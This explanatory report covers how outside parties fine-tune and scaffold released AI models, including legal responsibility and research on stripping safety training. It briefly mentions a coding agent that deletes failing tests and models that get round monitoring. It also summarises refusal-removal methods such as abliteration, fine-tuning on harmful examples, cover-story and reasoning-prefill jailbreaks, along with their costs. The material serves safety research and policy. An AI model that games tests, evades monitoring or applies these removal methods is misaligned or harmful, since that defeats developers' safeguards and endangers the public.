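# Fine-tuning and scaffolding of AI models by outside parties: the risks and who is legally responsible

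## Who can change an AI model after it is released

Fine-tuning and scaffolding are two ways of changing what an AI model does after its developer has finished training it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on additional data. A scaffold, also known as a harness, is software around an unchanged model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work. Anyone from a hobbyist to a multinational corporation can do either. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls these people and companies downstream developers; a shorter term is modifiers. Most of them want a model that suits their trade or language. But a modification can also remove protections that the original developer put in, or add abilities that the developer never tested, and it is then often unclear whether the developer or the modifier should be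 held responsible for the harm.

### From pretraining to release

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces in reply to an input. Training sets these numbers. Few companies publish what each step of training costs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has documented its Olmo 3 models from start to finish. The larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, illustrates the steps well.

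The developer first pretrains the model by running trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through it and adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including two shorter stages on selected and longer documents. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information, but the developer has not yet trained it to behave as an assistant or to refuse any requests.

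In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewards it for correct solutions to problems that a program can check. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends, is part of this stage and uses the same kinds of methods. Post-training is shorter than pretraining and uses far less data. It took the Olmo team about nine days. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 23.7 terabytes of data in pretraining and 180 gigabytes in post-training, less than one per cent as much.

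The table compares these steps with some other training runs. The Olmo hours come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), those for the Swiss model Apertus from *Apertus* (2025), and the rest from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The last column uses the same rate for every row, the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, although the chips differ.

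| Training step | GPU hours | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, pretraining | about 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek V3, training from scratch | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.05 million | $2.1 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training of the reasoning version | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training of the plain assistant | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B, adapting Google's Gemma to Southeast Asian languages | 1,350 | $2,700 |

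Both Olmo versions also share an earlier round of fine-tuning that took another 18,000 GPU hours. Morrison and colleagues do not separate safety training from the rest, so its share of these GPU hours is unknown.

A well-funded non-profit or a state can pay for the upper rows. Apertus, for example, ran on the machines of CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre. A university group or a small firm can afford the lower rows. But developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only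 a tenth of it went on the final training runs of released models. Experiments, synthetic data and basic research took most of the rest. Budgets have kept rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that covers far more than training.

A modifier pays for none of this, because a modifier starts from the finished model.

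### Open-weight and closed models

How much of a finished model an outsider can change depends on how the developer releases it. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where they can write prompts for it and build scaffolds around it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the data and the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore inspect the training data, screen requests, close accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. These checks can all fail, but each gives the developer a chance to notice a problem.

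Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models open source, but strictly that term requires more than released weights. Olmo 3 comes with its training data and code, while Meta's Llama models come without their training code and under a restrictive licence.

Developers protect both sorts of model with safeguards, which are measures against misuse, either trained into the weights or placed around them. Bengio and colleagues explain why safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to stop refusing or train it for a harmful use. (Another method, abliteration, edits the weights to remove the tendency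 to refuse.) Nobody monitors these changes, and the developer cannot recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous copy, which stops casual users, but other copies survive on private disks, and their owners do not have to install later fixes.

The same paper adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is about determined people. This is only somewhat reassuring, because one skilled person can publish a modified copy that unskilled people can use.

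The freedom to modify a model also has benefits. Communities that could never pay for pretraining can adapt a model to a language with few speakers online. Others tune one for legal drafting or medical notes. A user can keep sensitive records at home instead of sending them to a company's servers. Independent researchers can examine the model and find faults that its developer missed. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, whom MIT Technology Review interviewed in October 2026, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The same article describes a public quarrel between Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who favours more caution. Both executives have a financial stake in the outcome.

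Bengio and colleagues accept that, for a weak model, these benefits may outweigh the added risk. They describe a test of "marginal risk", which measures how much a release adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. But several releases can each add a small, acceptable risk by that test and together add a large one. The available open-weight models are also no longer weak. In early 2026 the report put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. By October, MIT Technology Review put the lag at only a few months, though closed models still held the top eight places on one leaderboard.

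### Four things a modification can do

Williams and colleagues divide the dangers of modifying a model into weakened safety features and improved capabilities, and note that either can be deliberate or accidental. In practice, most cases are of four kinds.

Someone may remove safeguards deliberately. For example, a crime novelist whose model keeps refusing to describe a poisoning might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing, or find a copy that a stranger has already altered. She means no harm, but her model will now answer a poisoner just as readily. This fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

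Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. If a shop fine-tunes a model on its old customer-service conversations to match the house style, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards, even though the data contains nothing harmful. The shop would have no reason to suspect this or test for it. Williams and colleagues point to experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2023, in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets weakened safeguards in both open and closed models.

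Training can also add abilities. In the everyday example in the last row of the table, about a week of training on eight chips improved a general model's command of Southeast Asian languages. The same method will work for chemistry or for breaking into computers, if the modifier has suitable data. Sometimes a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough to produce a highly capable model. An open model may therefore gain some of a closed model's abilities without anyone stealing the closed model's weights.

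A scaffold extends what a model can do without changing its weights. For example, an accountant might connect a closed model to her mailbox, a spreadsheet and a web browser, using a program that lets it plan the month's invoices, attempt the work, check the result and try again. The model gains no knowledge of accounting, but it can now complete work that it could previously only describe. Systems of this kind are called AI agents. Since a scaffold doesn't require access to the weights, it is the only one of the four routes open to every customer of a closed model that accepts requests from outside software. Scaffolds can also affect safeguards, because users sometimes get harmful answers by breaking a request into small, innocent-looking steps, and a program can do this for them.

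Nothing stops a modifier from combining these, say by removing a model's refusals, training it on a specialist subject and then giving it tools.

### Misuse and misalignment

The resulting harm can come from misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person directs the model to do something harmful, such as write a scam letter or malware. In misalignment, the model pursues something that nobody wanted. A mild example is a coding agent that deletes failing tests when its user has asked it to make them pass. The extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. In early 2026, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but that those capabilities were improving.

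Refusals are mainly a defence against misuse, so removing them matters most when the user is malicious. A novelist who removes them from her own model is in little danger from it. Misalignment, however, can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour well beyond the intended task, and the modifier may not notice. A scaffold makes any bad tendencies the model already has more dangerous, because a model with a company's passwords can do more damage than one that only produces text. Modifiers also inherit flaws from the original model, which according to Bengio and colleagues include an ability to get round monitoring. It is harder to test what a modified model will do for a well-meaning user, which is the concern with misalignment, than what it will do for a malicious one.

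The same report defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. A model that helps a criminal because he has removed its safeguards is therefore well aligned with him but badly aligned with everyone else. This is usually called misuse, because a person chose the harm.

### The concentration argument

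Lawmakers who want to limit these harms have mostly begun with the original developers. Their reasoning is that danger tends to rise with capability, capability depends heavily on pretraining, and hardly anyone can afford pretraining at the frontier. Regulating those few firms would therefore cover most of the risk while leaving everyone else alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this case in terms of computing power. The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP, and a common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^26. Only a few companies can manage such a run, and only once or twice a year. Apertus, for comparison, used about a fifteenth of that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that the capabilities fixed in pretraining will probably remain critical, and that some later enhancements work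 better on larger models, which also supports focusing on the frontier firms.

It is also more practical to regulate frontier developers first, because they have the money and staff to comply, while modifiers are scattered across the world. By early 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Williams and colleagues, who worry about modification more than most, still call it sensible to start with the original developers.

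One objection to compute thresholds is that risk can arise after training, among parties that no frontier rule covers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat the original training, and modifying the model takes too little compute to reach a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. But all the post-training for Olmo's reasoning version took about a tenth as many GPU hours (a rough guide to operations) as the base model, so it would probably fall below that cutoff, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. The assumption that there are few actors to regulate may also stop being true, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

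The objection also has a weakness, which is that Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models when they looked in 2025. They suspect this is partly because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. That is plausible, but they would also have found few cases if such harm were rare.

Who should be responsible for finding a modified model's dangerous abilities depends largely on where those abilities come from. If fine-tuning and scaffolds mostly bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the original developer can look for them before release by attacking its own model as a hostile modifier would. A rule aimed at a few frontier firms would then cover more of the risk than its critics think. If modifiers add new abilities, no test before release will find them, and someone else has to be responsible for looking.

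## Why safety training is easy to undo: evidence from inside the models

Experiments on the internals of open-weight models suggest that safety training mostly leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and adds a tendency to refuse. That tendency depends on a rather small part of the model's workings, so a modifier can undo it with a small change. If safety training erased the knowledge instead, a modifier would have to put it back, which could take a great deal of data and skill.

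### Low-rank fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each stage of its computation, the model multiplies a list of numbers by one of these matrices to get another list. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every matrix, and it needs a lot of memory because the training program stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the requirement at more than 560 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

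Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W and trains only a correction to it, so that the new weights are

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and so holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the modifier trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix as large as W, so the correction can alter every entry. But the entries can't vary independently, and the correction can shift the output in only eight directions. The rank is the number of those directions.

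Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were often enough. They trained corrections to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, for turning questions into database queries. Rank 1 corrections scored 73.4%, and rank 64 corrections scored 73.5%. The method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and the file that stored the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

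Low-rank fine-tuning mainly saves memory. Every training example still has to pass through the whole model, and training GPT-3 this way was only about 25% faster. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises later work by Schulman and colleagues (2025), in which a well-configured low-rank run matched full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the compute. The resulting models may still differ, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with very different structures. Low-rank fine-tuning can therefore be done on modest hardware, but it takes little compute only if the change itself needs little training.

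A low-rank correction is often enough, apparently because the model has already learned most of the features it needs during pretraining. Hu and colleagues compared a correction with the original weight matrix, W, and found that it amplified features that W already contained but did not emphasise, by a factor of about 21 in one layer of GPT-3. They did not expect a low rank to suit every task. For example, adapting a model to a language that was missing from its pretraining might require retraining the whole model.

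In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Very little mathematics fits into 26 bytes, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. They note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. The result also depends on the kind of training, since the model reached only 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained on worked solutions instead.

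These experiments on mathematics and database queries make it plausible that a small change could undo safety training, but the direct evidence comes from studies of refusal.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity. A direction is a pattern in which the numbers rise and fall together. Researchers have found directions that correspond to a text's sentiment, its language and many other features.

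Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction corresponding to refusal in the internal activations of 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a single direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

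Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights. It requires no further training, and the edit to each matrix has rank one, making it even simpler than the rank-8 correction above. It also does little damage to the model's other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

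The edited models still refused some requests. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied about 80% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% of requests without their developer's default instructions, but only 4% to 23% with them. Something besides the one direction evidently supported refusal in Llama 2, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the default instructions out. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

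### Is there really only one direction?

Later work has complicated this account. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for refusal directions in newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and found several that work independently of one another. They also found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and each mixture in these cones controls refusal.

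Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as a request being too vague or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed clearly, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals, with one producing moral disapproval and another a complaint that the request made no sense.

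Removal was less uniform, as suppressing the direction for one kind of refusal often left the others intact. But when Joad and colleagues derived a single direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds, suppressing it turned between 70% and 87% of refusals of harmful requests into compliance. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a core, with more specialised parts around it. The single-direction account is therefore too simple a description of the model, but someone who only wants to remove refusals may not need a better one. Researchers still use it as a working tool, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026), which studies two 8-billion-parameter models.

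Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model's internal activity can still represent a request as harmful while the model answers it. A modifier can therefore remove refusals without making the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

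Refusal may depend on so few directions inside a model partly because of how developers train for it, since *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a training method that spreads refusal over several redundant directions.

### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can depend on that text as well as on the model's internal activity. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave the model 100 harmful requests that it always refused, and pushed its internal activity away from refusal under different conditions.

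| Internal activity | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written afresh | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the altered model | 48% |

The model's original reasoning evidently helped it refuse, since it complied more often when Yang and colleagues removed that reasoning. Reasoning written while the model's internal activity was altered made it more likely to comply, and with that reasoning in place it still complied about half the time after they restored the activity to normal. They conclude that reasoning models resist internal changes better than ordinary ones, but this is true only while the original reasoning stays fixed. In ordinary use, a modified model writes new reasoning, and in that condition it answered 94%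 of the requests.

Other results are mixed. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed the refusal direction from three ordinary models and three reasoning counterparts. Refusals fell by an average of 74% in the ordinary models but only 29% in the reasoning ones. This is partly because two of the reasoning models already refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. But the third, a small Qwen model, still refused 71% afterwards, down from 81%. One of Halloran's models was the same DeepSeek model that Yang and colleagues used, and its refusals fell only from 45% to 26%. The methods differ, since Halloran deleted the direction while Yang and colleagues pushed against it and reported the layer where this worked best. However, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that a larger Qwen reasoning model answered 91% of harmful requests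 once the direction was deleted. So reasoning protects some models more than others, and nobody has yet shown that this protection is reliable.

### Shallow alignment

A different line of research looks at the model's replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, both versions assign a probability to each token that could come next. Qi and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

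D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained version gives token v, q(v) is the probability the base version gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two versions agree exactly and grows as they diverge. D was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that.

Those first tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. The safety-trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. The base model had received no safety training, but when Qi and colleagues began its reply with a similar refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the opening. The safety-trained models also often continued a harmful answer once it was under way.

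Safety training that changes only how a model begins its answers can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a base model has a 70% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and, once it has started, a 90% chance of giving a full answer. It then gives a full answer 63% of the time. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 1% and changes nothing else, the model gives a full answer less than 1% of the time and will do well in most tests. But a modifier can undo the training just by raising the chance of starting again, and fine-tuning does this quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on harmful examples, the probabilities of the early tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six adjustments to the weights.

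Researchers trace the problem to the training methods. People who write sample replies for training don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

Both models are small and old, but the pattern persists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard method still had a weak effect deep into a reply, and that training in ordered stages made the effect there 2.7 times stronger. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal activity grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it. The refusal direction and the shallow opening may both reflect a single mechanism that determines, at about the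 start of the reply, whether the model refuses.

### Why knowledge from pretraining survives

Safety training rewards a model for refusing to explain how to make a poison. The model earns the same reward whether it has lost the relevant chemistry or still has it and refuses, so nothing in the process favours removing the knowledge. Removing it would also make the model worse at answering students and pharmacists, whose questions draw on the same chemistry.

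Abliteration provides the clearest evidence that the knowledge remains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could teach a model their content, but abliteration uses no answers, so an abliterated model must have learned anything it can explain about poisons before the edit. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that harmful knowledge persisted even under some safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. Refusal may also predate safety training. Joad and colleagues cite findings by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that base models already refuse a fair number of harmful requests, which suggests that safety training strengthens a tendency picked up from human writing.

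The original developer can therefore find such abilities before release by testing a copy of its model with the refusals removed.

### From refusals to harm

A model that no longer refuses is not necessarily dangerous, because fewer refusals are, as Halloran puts it, "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability". Most of these experiments count how often a model complies with requests from a standard list. One request in the study by Arditi and colleagues was for an article defaming a US president, which most people could write without help. A program usually grades the replies, judging whether their content is harmful but not whether their instructions would work.

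A common way to count refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can miss most of them. Yang and colleagues checked the method against human judgements of 50 replies from their reasoning model, and it identified only 36% of the refusals. A second model, trained to grade replies, identified 84%.

The experiments also cover only models whose weights researchers can access, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They explain well why refusals are so easy to remove from those models. To find out whether removing refusals harms anyone, researchers have to test whether the models' answers are correct and useful to someone who could not have found the information elsewhere, and then look for cases in which people have used those answers.

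## Experiments that remove safeguards on purpose

Researchers have been removing the safeguards from finished models since at least 2023, mostly to find out how much data, money and skill it takes. So far it has taken little data or money. The results vary more on how good the modified models are, which matters because a model that answers every request badly is not much use to a criminal.

### Ten harmful examples

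After the experiments on ordinary datasets described earlier, Qi and colleagues (2023) ran a second set with openly harmful data. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 10 to 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the replies.

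Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of harmful replies from about 2% to nearly 90% for GPT-3.5, and from almost none to about half for Llama 2. With 100 examples, Llama 2 reached about 80%. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20.

Ten answers can hardly have taught the models much about poisons or malware, which fits the evidence that safety training does not remove such knowledge. Halloran notes that later tests also removed safeguards from leading closed models, using the fine-tuning services that developers sell to customers.

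### Badllama 3

By 2024 the interesting question was how quickly someone could remove the safeguards from a better model. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports experiments at Palisade Research on Llama 3, then among the best open-weight model families. Volkov used low-rank fine-tuning and two private question-and-answer datasets, one with about 5,000 pairs and the other with about 18,000.

Removing the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods, including abliteration, cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. Volkov also modified the smaller model in half an hour on a free Google service. By his count, the same job had needed hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

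The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, and adding that file to a copy of Llama 3 immediately removes the model's refusals.

Volkov tested the modified models on HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests. They complied about as often as other models do under the most effective jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Their scores on exam-style multiple-choice questions barely fell.

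### GLM-5.3

Those models are weak by present standards. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026, is more capable. It builds working cyberattacks almost as often as a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic researchers studied GLM-5.3 and removed its refusals by abliteration (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

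Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on that study, reports that the modification took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. It cut the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in performance on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practiced team would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or about $1,200. Even 2,200 hours is less than a thousandth of the GPU time it took to train DeepSeek V3.

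In a separate test, researchers put GLM-5.3 in a simulated world and asked it directly to attack a critical system. It refused, and they then tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each.

| Method | Changes the weights? | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | No | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | No | 92% |
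| Abliteration | Yes | 100% |

Fifty runs without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. The first two figures show that much of the drop in GLM-5.3's refusals from over 90% came before anyone changed its weights, so abliteration contributed less here than the total drop suggests.

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. But only the cover story was a fair test because, as Vonk explains, Anthropic's service doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or give them access to its weights. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between open-weight and closed release more than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

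Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's post says that GLM-5.3 came "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish safety testing and hardening. Both accounts may be right if Z.ai hardened refusals that anyone with the weights could then remove. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the work, which they can do because the weights are public.

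### What removal has cost

The table lists these experiments by date. Volkov gives a time but no cost for Llama 2 13B, so the cost shown is an estimate at $2 an hour, the rate that Anthropic's figures imply.

| Year | Model | Method | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (size not public) | Fine-tuning through OpenAI, 10 examples | Not given | Under $0.20 |
| 2023 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Tens of GPU hours | Under $200 |
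| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 (its predecessor has 744 billion) | Abliteration, first attempt | 2,200 GPU hours | $4,400 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Abliteration by a practised team (estimate) | 600 GPU hours | $1,200 |

The table's rows list costs for different things, so the more than thousandfold increase between 2024 and 2026 doesn't show that removing safeguards became that much more expensive.

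Size accounts for part of the increase, but probably not much. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Volkov's time roughly in proportion, from 5 minutes to 45. At that rate a model of 744 billion parameters would need about eight GPU hours, which is a long way short of 600, let alone 2,200. Volkov's figures are times for a single run of a method that already worked. Anthropic's total seems to include working out the method, since its researchers thought that practice would save almost three-quarters of the hours. Some of the remainder may have gone on testing, or on the trouble of spreading so large a model over many chips. (Volkov's models each fitted on one.)

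The prices aren't directly comparable either, because OpenAI's customers paid a retail charge for training, while the other rows are rental prices for different chips in different years. The results also differ because each team counted refusals on its own list of requests, and a run that leaves a model refusing half the time costs less than one that leaves it hardly refusing at all. No row includes wages or the cost of writing several thousand harmful answers, and a week of a skilled engineer's time would cost more than most of the sums in the table.

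Volkov expected the cost to fall by a further factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. Testing that would mean repeating the job on the same model with newer methods, and none of the later experiments in the table did this. Still, even the most expensive experiment listed is within reach of a small firm or a determined individual. Running the modified model costs extra. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so anyone without it has to rent.

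### The safety gap

None of these costs indicates how much danger the safeguards were holding back. A cheap removal is unimportant if the model behind the refusals knows nothing. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has proposed a measure that takes both into account. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = a × c

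where a is the share of questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly, and c is the share of dangerous requests with which it complies. The safety gap is E after someone has removed the safeguards, minus E before.

The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit ignores the written reply and records whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The compliance figure comes from 1,111 open questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote these questions, and another program classifies each reply by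 whether it complies.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the multiple-choice questions right and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability (E) is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Someone then removes its safeguards, and it complies with 90% of the requests. Its score on the questions is still 80%, so the model has learned nothing new, but E rises eighteenfold to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The safety gap is the difference between the two values of E, 0.68.

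If removal leaves accuracy unchanged, as it does here, the calculation can be written as

gap = a × (c after − c before)

A smaller model with an accuracy of 55% and the same 0.85 change in compliance would have a gap of 0.55 × 0.85, or about 0.47. The gap can therefore grow with model size even when developers train every model to refuse equally well, because a larger model gives more correct answers once it stops refusing.

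Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. The Qwen 2.5 family, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

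The original models all had an E below 0.05, except one 70-billion-parameter version that complied more readily. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest Llama was about as safe as the smallest, because the difference appeared only after the safeguards were removed. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested copies of their models without safeguards.

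The measure is crude in several ways. A fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing at random. If the models guess whenever they don't know, accuracies of 55% and 85% mean that they know the answers to 40% and 80% of the questions. The largest Llama would then know twice as many answers as the smallest, although its accuracy is only about 1.5 times as high. In this respect, the published figures understate how fast the danger grows with model size.

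Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model complies as often with requests it can answer correctly as with those it can't. If accuracy is 80% and compliance is 50%, the product is 40%, but the true share of requests that get a correct answer could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The possible error is small once a model complies with nearly every request.

A more serious worry is that the accuracy test uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous requests. They also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

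### Fine-tuning compared with abliteration

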